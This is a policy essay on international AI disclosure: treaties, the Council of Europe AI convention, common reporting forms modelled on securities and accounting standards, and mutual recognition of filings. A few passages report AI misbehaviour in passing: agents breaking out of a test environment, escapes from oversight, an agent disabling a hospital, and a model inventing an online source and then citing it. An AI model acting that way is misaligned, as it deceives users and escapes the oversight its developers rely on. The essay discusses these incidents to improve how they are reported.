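The bank supervisors in the Basel Committee could largely act under powers they already had, so they mainly needed to agree on the content of their standard. With a treaty, each new version would also have had to go back through every parliament. Finance ministries also wanted to avoid binding rules because a minister trying to rescue a bank over a weekend doesn't want to worry about a challenge before a tribunal.

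Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a treaty that took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, a member can promise to admit foreign banks and treat them like its own. If it breaks the promise, other members can bring a case and may eventually retaliate. But an annex allows every member to take measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or keeping the financial system stable, provided it doesn't use them to avoid its commitments. The annex sets no capital ratio or reporting standard, and it exempts members from revealing confidential information that their public bodies hold.

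Panama tested the exception in a complaint it began in December 2012, after Argentina imposed tougher conditions on financial firms from countries that did not share tax information. In 2015 a WTO panel found that Argentina had not shown a rational link between two of the measures and its prudential reasons. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on another point in April 2016, and Panama won nothing. The Appellate Body itself lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, which shows that even a binding disputes procedure depends on the continued consent of the largest members.

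So governments made market access binding and kept control of safety rules at home. The case for doing the same with AI is weaker because most AI institutes lack the domestic powers that bank supervisors had. Legislatures would have to grant those powers by statute, and a treaty is only one way to get them to do so. A trade treaty can also restrict disclosure. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops a government from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale, though regulators may still require it for a specific investigation. A safety report is not source code, but it would help if a future disclosure treaty specified whether such restrictions cover safety reports.

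### The Council of Europe's convention

The existing treaty closest to the subject is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

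Article 8 requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. The Council of Europe (2024) suggests in an explanatory report that transparency could include explaining a system's purpose, known limitations and training methods. It also expects states to balance openness against trade secrets and national security. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A state could meet Article 8 with a law like California's or with much weaker requirements.

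Article 14 comes closer to regulator reporting. States must make sure that authorised bodies receive relevant documentation on systems that could significantly affect human rights. The article is meant to help people contest decisions, so it is more useful to a claimant refused a benefit by an algorithm than to a hospital locked out of its records by an AI agent. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. It doesn't require anyone to send the results to a regulator.

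Article 24, "Reporting obligation", requires governments to report on what they have done to apply the convention, not on AI incidents. They must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of member states with no fixed schedule. Article 26 requires each party to have independent oversight bodies with enough powers, expertise and resources, but existing bodies can fill this role.

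Article 25 is the closest the convention comes to intergovernmental notification. Parties must exchange "relevant and useful information" about significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. But they must do so only "as appropriate", and the article specifies no deadline, recipient or list of events. Governments also can't share information they don't have. If the convention were in force and a developer's agent disabled a hospital in Oslo, Norway might have to share some information with the other parties if it knew about the incident. The developer would have to report it only if Norwegian law or another domestic law required that.

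**Private developers.** The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary. An American administration could therefore ratify the convention and offer the White House accord as its measure for frontier developers, though other parties might dispute whether it was enough. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), the EU has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

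**Security and research.** A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. This could cover a private laboratory testing a model's hacking ability for an intelligence agency, but the convention would still cover any civilian uses of the same model. National defence is outside the convention altogether. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. After the Hugging Face break-in, lawyers could have argued either way about whether this research exemption applied. The duty to exchange information under Article 25 would apply even if it did.

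The convention allows only one reservation, which is for federations. The central government must still comply, but on matters that belong to its constituent states, it may only have to inform them and encourage them to act. The American laws that require frontier developers to report are all state laws, so this clause could matter a good deal if the United States ever joined.

The convention was not in force in December 2026. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but as of 23 October Overheid.nl listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member state, at least four more signatories must ratify, including three that are. A waiting period of more than three months follows, so if all four ratified on 15 December 2026,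 the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. Two years after the convention opened for signature in Vilnius, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had all signed it, but none had ratified it.

The convention may have influence even without incident reports. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal study, argues that the convention's principles can help interpret evolving human-rights standards. That could help someone who brings a case after an AI system has harmed them, but it won't warn hospitals in other countries about the system.

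### Three designs for something stronger

Villalobos and Maas consider a new framework convention on AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. One of the convention's protocols could deal with disclosure. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty with demanding duties for any developer that trains a model above a compute threshold. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in an open letter for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for models with advanced hacking abilities (summarised in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

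| | Framework convention with a disclosure protocol | Threshold treaty | Standards body with a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | States first; developers once domestic law applies the protocol | Developers above the threshold, through domestic law | Developers and testers that adopt the standards, or that a law obliges to follow them |
| What triggers disclosure | Events that the protocol defines | Training above a compute threshold | A significant security incident |
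| What outsiders learn | Whatever the protocol lists | Findings from audits of models, security and governance | Registry entries, eventually public |
| Who can act on it | Bodies that the parties set up | A network of AI safety institutes able to pause development | The new body, with powers that governments would have to settle |
| What must happen first | Ratification, then a protocol | Ratification and agreement on a threshold | Funding and a first group of willing companies |

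After joining a framework convention, states may never agree on the protocol. Governments would then take credit for joining, while the general duties changed little. The record is mixed. States agreed on a framework convention for the ozone layer in 1985 and followed it two years later with the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

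Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but strong, specific duties from the start on issues where states already agree. For frontier AI, the convention might oblige every party with a frontier developer to require a published safety framework and to name a contact for urgent warnings. The definition of a serious incident, on which the laws differ most, could wait for the protocol. The hybrid is a good approach, but having some agreement at the start does not guarantee strong duties. The Council of Europe's negotiators also had some agreement to build on, yet they left each state to choose how to treat private companies.

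A threshold treaty is more definite, but it could lock in the wrong number for years. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for regulatory thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The best number also changes as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could be matched with 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, well below the American threshold. One proposal they review calls for governments to meet at least once a year to revise the figure, and another calls for revisions as often as every couple of months. A treaty that requires unanimous amendments couldn't be revised that often.

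Drafters could put the disclosure duty in the treaty and let a technical body set the threshold. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten limits on chemicals it already controls by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds those who voted against it. Governments may hesitate to give up a veto over a technology they consider strategic, but they might give one up over rules that only require disclosure.

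The power to pause development is harder to defend on present evidence. Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation as immature, and cite the British institute's view that tests can't certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. If regulators use the threshold only to decide who must disclose, a mistake wastes some of a developer's staff time. If they use it with uncertain tests to stop a training run, a mistake could delay the developer by months. A threshold treaty limited to disclosure would be easier to justify and probably easier to ratify, though it would disappoint people who see the pause as the treaty's main purpose.

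The scientists' registry could start soonest, but without legal powers it would depend on voluntary reports, and the most careful companies report the most. Suppose company A has ten incidents and reports nine, while company B has forty and reports four. The registry will make A look more than twice as dangerous as B. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. They wanted organisations to adopt strict containment standards at once, including initially cutting new frontier models off from outside networks, while governments worked on a more formal regime. In the meantime, each legislature could require its own developers to copy their incident reports to the registry. If the registry covered only security incidents, it would still miss many biological risks.

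### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment that summarises existing research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to governments and other groups. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

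The panel can't demand documents from a developer or receive confidential incident reports, but it could compare the safety reports that companies publish and point out where they use the same word for different measurements. It could also use the anonymised incident summaries that California will start publishing in 2027, and explain which facts are missing. Researchers would then have better evidence for changing the common form.

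The Dialogue's main advantage is its membership. Most UN members have no frontier developer and don't belong to the network of AI institutes, so they have had little say in the rules that will determine whether anyone warns them. They could use the Dialogue to ask for a place on the contact list, which would put no burden on developers. Neither body can make the United States agree, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

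### A rule for deciding

For each task, governments can decide whether a treaty is needed by asking whether each agency can do its part under existing law, and whether any government would gain by quietly dropping the arrangement once other countries rely on it. If the agencies have the powers they need and no government would gain by leaving, a network of agencies is enough. If the agencies lack those powers, they need legislation, with or without a treaty. If a government would gain by leaving, the arrangement will probably need a treaty to last.

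| Disclosure task | Can it start without a treaty? | Can it last without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Common form, shared terms and contact list | Yes | Yes; leaving brings little benefit |
| Comparing test methods | Yes; the institutes already do it | Yes |
| Publishing safety frameworks and known risks | Yes, under domestic law or voluntarily | Yes, while the main home jurisdictions keep their laws |
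| Registry of publicly known incidents | Yes | Yes, if somebody pays for it |
| Passing a developer's confidential report abroad | Only where domestic law allows it | Perhaps between close allies; probably not among many states |
| Warning others of a danger that the home state could exploit | Yes, as a favour | No |
| International body with compulsory funding and a right to demand reports | No | No |

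The duty to warn is the hardest case, because states are least likely to keep up a custom of mutual favours when they have the most to gain from staying silent. The Council of Europe's convention would not solve this, because a party could invoke the national security exclusion in such a case. A treaty on warnings would need a narrower exclusion, perhaps one that lets a state withhold how an attack works but requires it to name the affected software and the fix. If the home states refuse even that, other governments can still build everything in the first four rows, but they should expect to learn about the most dangerous flaws late.

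## Agree on a common form for disclosures and incident reports

Officials can write a common form without first deciding which companies must fill it in, and governments already want similar documents. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks in 2024 and found that they most often called for technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports. Most of the frameworks gave little detail about what each document should contain.

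To write the form, officials have to define its terms, choose a small core that everyone must complete, leave room for national additions, pick a format that computers can read, and name a body to maintain it. Securities regulators and accountants have attempted all five steps, with mixed results.

### Terms and compulsory fields

The common form can record facts and leave each authority to apply its own law, so that countries don't first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. The laws differ most on that definition, and negotiators could spend years on it. A developer would state whether anyone died or was injured, whether infrastructure stopped working and later recovered, and whether the model deceived its developer. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento could reach different legal conclusions from the same answers.

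Statutory deadlines start at different moments, so the form needs separate fields for when the event began, when staff first suspected it, when they confirmed it, and when they connected it to their model. Each authority can then calculate its deadline from the date its own law uses. If every country also uses the same reference number for an incident, regulators won't count it twice.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing an incident reporting system: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have materialised, how authorities enforce the duty to report, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. A common form only has to standardise how reports describe the type of incident and how far the risk materialised, and governments can decide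 the rest for themselves.

Those descriptions do need shared terms. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that some existing databases hold only general accounts of what happened, others lack the fields an analyst needs, and the databases have no common set of categories.

### IOSCO's ten headings

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell shares in several countries had to write a different prospectus for each. In September 1998, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the securities regulators' counterpart to the Basel Committee, published disclosure standards for foreign issuers, though it could not order anyone to use them. The standards have ten headings, including the company's business, directors, major shareholders and financial information.

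The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put IOSCO's disclosure standards into effect a year later by rewriting Form 20-F, the main form for foreign companies listed in the United States. Items 1 to 10 of the new form followed IOSCO's ten headings in the same order. The SEC added its own requirements after these, starting with item 11, on a company's exposure to market risks such as changes in interest rates. The EU took longer. Its 2003 prospectus directive required the European Commission to base the contents of a prospectus on international standards, IOSCO's in particular, and the Commission wrote detailed lists into a regulation the next year.

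Form 20-F is a good model for combining a common core with national additions. An investor who has read one knows where to look for the major shareholders in the next, and the extra American items do not make them harder to find. California could likewise put its questions about models for internal use after a common core.

But two companies could fill in IOSCO's heading on financial information with accounts prepared under different rules. Investors could use the headings to find each company's profit, but the headings could not make those profits comparable.

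### Accounting convergence after 2002

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in the United States and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London write most of the world's important accounting standards. In September 2002 they met in Norwalk, Connecticut, and agreed to make their standards compatible. The EU had decided that summer to require its listed companies to use the IASB's standards from 2005, which gave the IASB a market large enough for American officials to take seriously.

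Foreign companies listed in New York could already file accounts under other standards, but they had to attach a reconciliation recalculating their profit and equity under American rules. In November 2007 the SEC voted to drop this requirement for companies that used the international standards. It cited the boards' progress, the growing number of countries using the standards, and the cost of preparing two sets of figures. Its staff had also reviewed the accounts of more than a hundred foreign companies and had begun to exchange information with European supervisors. American exchanges' worries about losing foreign listings to London must have helped too.

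The SEC exempted companies from reconciling their accounts only if they used the standards exactly as the IASB had issued them. The EU had removed part of a rule on hedging, mainly to help banks, so companies that relied on the European version would have to resume reconciling after a short transition. A country can add questions to a common form without changing the core for everyone else, but removing a core question makes its companies' answers harder to compare.

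In 2008 the SEC published a timetable under which large American companies might have switched to the international standards from 2014, but it never decided whether to go ahead. Its staff finished a long study in July 2012 without recommending adoption. They reported concerns about the cost of switching, the IASB's funding, uneven application between countries, and American influence over future standards. The IASB and its American counterpart still issued nearly identical standards on revenue in 2014, but they chose different rules for how banks should count expected loan losses.

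Tax law created another obstacle. Suppose a company buys one barrel of oil for $60 and a second for $80, then sells one for $100. Its profit is $40 if it assumes it sold the older barrel and $20 if it assumes it sold the newer one. American accounting standards allow the second assumption, but international standards forbid it. American tax law lets a company use that assumption to calculate its tax only if it also uses it in its accounts for shareholders. Fully adopting the international standards would therefore have raised many companies' tax bills unless Congress changed the law.

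The SEC found it much easier to accept a common standard from foreign companies than to impose it on American ones, because accepting it didn't require any American company to change. Officials designing an AI form should expect similar resistance where an existing domestic law, contract or tax rule depends on the old terms.

### One standard, different accounts

Companies that use the same standard can still produce very different figures. In 2011 European banks and insurers applied the same international standard to decide how much value their Greek government bonds had lost. In their half-year accounts, some cut the value by about 21 per cent, using their own estimates because few of the bonds were trading. Others used market prices and cut it by about half. A holding that had cost €100 million could therefore appear as about €79 million in one bank's accounts and €50 million in another's.

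Research on whole markets supports this. *Incentives versus Standards* (Ball, Robin and Wu, 2003) found that companies in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were slow to admit losses, even though standards there were similar to British, American or international ones. It attributed this to the incentives of managers and auditors. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail, Leuz and Verdi, 2008) examined 26 countries that made the international standards compulsory, and found benefits for investors only where companies had reasons to be transparent and legal enforcement was strong.

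Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) separated the two causes more carefully in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. In Europe, shares became easier to trade after the switch only in five countries that had tightened enforcement at about the same time. Companies under tighter enforcement that didn't change standards saw similar gains. This suggests that much of the improvement credited to the standards came from enforcement, though easier trading is only an indirect measure of how honest a company's accounts are.

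A common AI form will likewise be worth most to regulators who have the staff to question the answers.

### The Hiroshima form

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and they later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, to monitor how companies applied it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting form, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Its 39 questions were largely open-ended. The first, for example, is how an organisation defines and classifies risks, followed by an empty box for the answer.

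*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025. The filers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, nine Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of other organisations' AI, so their answers to the same question often concerned different activities.

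OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found some patterns in the answers. Organisations that build highly capable models set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger companies have more advanced evaluation methods. Few organisations had put watermarks or similar technical labels on AI-generated content, though most told users in other ways that AI was involved. The companies were describing themselves, and nobody had to verify their reports before publication. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributed the wide variation in the reports partly to the unstructured form.

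The OECD (2026) released version 2.0 on 28 May. Organisations now tick boxes as well as write text, and the form shows which questions suit model developers, application developers or deployers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use it, compared with 25 that had filed under the first version. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the 57. Anthropic was not on the list the OECD published in May, though a company can file without pledging first.

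The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes several questions relevant to regulators of frontier models. Developers state whether they set thresholds for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, whether a national AI safety institute took part in external testing, and with whom they share incident reports. They can also tick boxes for isolating test environments and restricting a model's internet access during tests.

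The weakness is that a tick records only that a practice exists. A company that gives two employees an afternoon to attack its model can tick "internal red teaming", as can one that gives fifty specialists three months. A developer could also have truthfully ticked the boxes on isolation shortly before its agents broke out of a test environment. Organisations report whether and how they publish evaluation results, with links, but the questions on testing and transparency have no field for the results themselves. The revision makes the reports easier to sort and may bring in many smaller companies, as the OECD intended, but it does not let readers compare two models.

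### The OECD's incident framework

The OECD has a separate framework for incidents, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drafted with a group of outside experts in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, an international portal for product recalls, and a monitor that collects incidents from the news. They found 88 possible criteria and kept 29. Most of these appeared in at least three sources, and the rest supplied essential details that the others missed. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory, and countries can keep their own rules alongside the framework.

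Its definition of an incident covers nearly the same kinds of harm as the EU AI Act's, but does not require the harm to be serious. A second category, the "AI hazard", covers events that could plausibly have led to such harm, so the form can be used to record near misses even where no law requires reporting them.

Anyone should be able to submit a report, including a patient or a journalist. This openness is useful, but the way the form's fields were selected probably favoured facts that outsiders can observe. News reports and recall notices seldom mention whether a developer had switched off a model's safeguards or which internal version was running. Perset and colleagues accept that some authorities may need extra guidelines to obtain information about causes and remedies from people with privileged access. For a frontier developer, causes and remedies would be among the most important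 fields.

The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) describes OpenAI's promise in September to report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development onwards and whether or not anyone was harmed. In one of the first six cases, a model in development created a source on the internet and then cited it to answer a question. To record an event like that, a common form would need a field for the stage of development and would have to accept "no harm" as an answer.

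### International and European standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have published several standards on AI. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards that set requirements from those that explain how to test for them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing its risks. ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to measure whether a system sorts items into the right categories. A developer could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for orderly management, but a regulator could not learn from the certificate whether the developer's model can attack a hospital network.

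Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative think these standards could add the discipline that frontier developers' own safety frameworks lack. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, they propose that crossing a capability threshold should trigger the kind of documented review risk managers already know. Such a review would help regulators follow how a company made a decision, but regulators would still need test results to judge whether the decision was right.

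In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Most of this work concerns high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and the committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. The Code of Practice covers frontier models instead. Its model documentation form shows whether each item goes to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies that build on the model. The Code also lists what an incident report should contain, including the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause.

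| Document | For frontier models? | What a common form could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima form 2.0 | Partly; the code behind it was, but the new version reaches far wider | Questions sorted by the organisation's role |
| OECD incident framework | No; it covers any AI system | A short compulsory core; the category for near misses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | No | Named responsibilities and records of decisions |
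| European standards for high-risk systems | No | Little until the EU extends them to general-purpose models |
| EU Code's documentation form and incident list | Documentation form: all general-purpose models; incident list: yes | A mark on each item for who may see it; root causes |

### One result in three reports

An invented case shows which fields a regulator needs. Three developers run the same hacking test, which has 100 tasks. The models they test are equally capable. With its safeguards off, each has a 30 per cent chance of completing any task on any attempt. Their published reports could read:

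- Developer A: our model completed 30 per cent of the tasks.
- Developer B: our model completed 97 per cent of the tasks.
- Developer C: our model completed 6 per cent of the tasks.

B allowed ten attempts at each task and counted a task as complete if any attempt succeeded. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so B expects to complete about 97 tasks. C left its safeguards on, and its model refused 80 of the 100 tasks and completed 30 per cent of the other 20, which is 6. All three reports are true, but a reader would think B's model was sixteen times as dangerous as C's.

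| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | As released | Five weeks before release | As released |
| Tools allowed | Code editor and web access | Code editor and web access | Code editor and web access |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Safeguards | Off | Off | On |
| Attempts refused | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Successful attempts | 30 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 | 6 of 100 |

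With these fields, anyone can work out that each model succeeded in 30 per cent of the attempts it actually made. The regulator also learns that B has not reported a result for the version it sold. If B trained the model further in those five weeks, its ability may have changed.

The raw counts matter because no formula can replace them. If a model could always complete 30 of the tasks and never the other 70, ten attempts would give the same 30 per cent as one. C's figure also rests on only 20 attempts, so chance could easily have moved it by 20 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 9 for A's. C's model may also have refused the tasks it was best at. If C had withheld the tools as well, no calculation could have made the results comparable, and somebody would have had to run the test again.

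Regulators should ask for test results with safeguards both on and off. Results with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do, and results with them off show what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The form should also include the version of the test, the time limit for each attempt, and the name of whoever ran it. Developers can provide all this without publishing the test tasks. Publishing them could help attackers and let other developers train their models on the answers. The public repository promised in the Paris Call would be a sensible place for these records.

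Chinese institutions may be willing to use such a record too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing with a colleague from Cambridge, calls for model evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of these governments would therefore have no established form to give up.

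### Format and maintenance

A regulator that receives the table above as a scanned page will have to retype it. Financial regulators dealt with this problem by giving each figure a tag from a shared dictionary, so a computer can find net income in thousands of filings at once. The SEC began to require tags from large American companies in 2009. Foreign companies that used international accounting standards had to wait because the SEC did not approve a dictionary for those standards until March 2017, more than nine years after it had accepted accounts prepared under them. Companies can also create tags for items the dictionary lacks, but each new tag makes the data a little harder to compare.

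The AI dictionary will go out of date faster, since a field for "tools allowed" would have meant little for the chatbots of 2022. An organization therefore has to revise it on a schedule and keep old versions, so that analysts can still read last year's reports. The OECD has a secretariat and has already revised one form, but China is not a member. The network of AI institutes knows more about what changes a test score. Brookings (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has a pilot project called "Zero Drafts" that is working towards standards for model documentation. The institutes could reasonably write the evaluation fields, while the OECD publishes the dictionary and handles the incident fields.

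Whoever maintains the form will come under pressure to change it. In October 2008, with banks failing, European governments demanded that the International Accounting Standards Board let banks reclassify some assets and so avoid reporting further losses on them. The board changed its standard within days and skipped its usual public consultation.

### How forms go wrong

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical American company's annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, to nearly 50,000 words, and became more repetitive. New disclosure requirements explained most of the growth. In 2020 the SEC told companies with risk descriptions longer than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages. An AI form can limit boilerplate, text so general that any company could have written it, by using numbers where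 possible, accepting "not tested" as an answer, and making developers mark what has changed since their last report.

Open-ended questions with no length limit also make longer answers look like more effort. Among the first Hiroshima reports in Bogen and colleagues' list, Microsoft's was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. A hurried reader may take a longer report as a sign of better risk management, although page count doesn't measure that. Tick boxes create a similar problem, because the company with the most ticks looks the most careful.

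Companies that filed Hiroshima reports strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty. This argument serves their interests, but the invented test supports it. Ranking developers by headline score would put developer B last because it tested its model hardest. Regulators who want to compare companies should wait until the form's fields are good enough, and then compare only equivalent results.

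The companies that must follow a standard often help to write it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Some of this is unavoidable, because developers employ many of the people who understand the tests. But companies can use their influence to delay a standard, as they did in accounting. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave executives as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies lobbied hard, the US Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and FASB retreated. It did not make the change compulsory until 2004, after the Enron scandal.

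OpenAI's reporting scheme carries a milder version of the same risk. It goes further than any of the state laws by including harmless events, but OpenAI chose the categories and can change them. If Anthropic and Google each invented their own categories, nobody could combine the companies' totals. Regulators could use OpenAI's list as a first draft, test it against other companies' incidents, and make the final decision on which fields are compulsory.

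## Decide when to accept another jurisdiction's filing

Even when two authorities agree on a common form, a developer may still have to file it with both unless one accepts a filing made with the other. Accepting that filing requires trust as well as a common form, because the authority relies on foreign officials to notice if the filing is incomplete or false.

### Four ways to treat a foreign filing

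A host regulator that demands a full local filing gets answers to its own questions and can punish false answers without help from abroad. The main drawback is that a developer who describes the same model separately for ten authorities will probably produce ten slightly different descriptions, and nobody outside the company will know which is right.

The regulator can instead accept the foreign filing with a local annex. If a Californian report answers 40 of the regulator's 50 questions, the developer submits that report and answers the other ten in the annex. The local disclosure duty stays in force, so the regulator can still act against a false statement in either document. Someone has to match the two sets of questions, which is tedious unless both authorities started from a common form.

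Under substituted compliance, the host assesses the foreign rules once, and a developer that follows them at home then meets the host's disclosure requirement. The EU calls this equivalence. This arrangement frees the host's staff for other work but makes the host dependent on foreign enforcement. The host can grant it without asking for anything in return and can withdraw it unilaterally.

Under mutual recognition, two jurisdictions each accept compliance with the other's rules as satisfying their own. Such an agreement takes the longest to negotiate, but it may last longer because each side would lose something by ending it. It suits countries whose companies want to enter each other's markets, which describes very few pairs in frontier AI.

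In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, while keeping the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. That power would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. They acknowledged that no state can build a system of mutual assurances alone. Any state can write the emergency power into its own law, however, and should probably do so before it starts relying on foreign regulators.

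### When companies follow the strictest market

Sometimes companies make the regulators' decision unnecessary by applying one strict rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect. It happens when a market is too large to abandon and separate versions of a product would cost more than applying the strict rule worldwide. Caputo and colleagues hope a well-designed British law could produce a "London Effect".

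Public disclosure spreads this way with almost no effort, since officials anywhere can read what a developer publishes for California. But a developer can easily send a confidential report to Brussels and nothing to Nairobi. The regulators who most need warnings from abroad will therefore gain the least from this effect.

It also isn't clear which market has the strictest rules. California requires developers to publish more, the EU requires them to disclose more detail in confidence, and Illinois requires a yearly audit. A cautious developer could meet all three sets of rules by keeping one large internal file and sending each authority the parts it asks for. The filings would then be consistent, but each authority would still have to receive and check its own.

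### The United States and Canada, 1991

In 1985 the SEC asked how companies might sell shares in the United States, Britain and Canada without writing three prospectuses. Britain dropped out, and in July 1991 the SEC and the Canadian provincial regulators began the multijurisdictional disclosure system. It lets a large Canadian company sell securities to Americans using its Canadian prospectus and a few extra American pages. Canadian officials review the document, and the SEC normally does not. American companies can do the same in Canada.

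The SEC accepts Canadian companies' prospectuses but kept two protections. American investors can still sue under American law if a prospectus misleads them. Companies selling ordinary shares also had to attach the usual annex reconciling their accounts to American accounting rules. The SEC planned to drop this requirement after two years but decided in 1993 to keep it. Most Canadian companies had to file the reconciliation until Canada moved to international accounting standards in 2011.

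Canadian companies have used the system heavily, while few American companies have needed it, since they can raise money at home. The United States still had a reason to agree, because Canadian companies had often excluded their American shareholders from takeover bids and offers of new shares to avoid American paperwork. The system gave those companies less reason to exclude them.

### The United States and Australia, 2008

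On 25 August 2008 the SEC, the Australian government and Australia's securities regulator signed a mutual recognition arrangement for stock exchanges and brokers. An Australian exchange could have applied to serve certain American investors under Australian supervision, and American exchanges could have done the same in Australia. The idea came partly from a 2007 article by two SEC officials, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, who proposed that the SEC exempt foreign firms after assessing the rules and supervision in their home countries.

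Lehman Brothers failed three weeks after the signing. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, left in January 2009, and his successor had to rebuild the agency's reputation after it missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. No exchange or broker appears to have received an exemption under the arrangement. Nothing had gone wrong in Australia, whose banks came through the crisis better than America's. But the arrangement only set out how officials would consider exemptions, so new officials could let it lapse by doing nothing. By contrast, the system with Canada was in the SEC's published rules, so ending it would have required a public decision.

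### The United States and the EU, 2013–2016

After the financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed that traders should put standard derivatives through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects margin, a deposit that covers the loss if one of them fails to pay. The Americans and Europeans then wrote separate laws to carry out the agreement.

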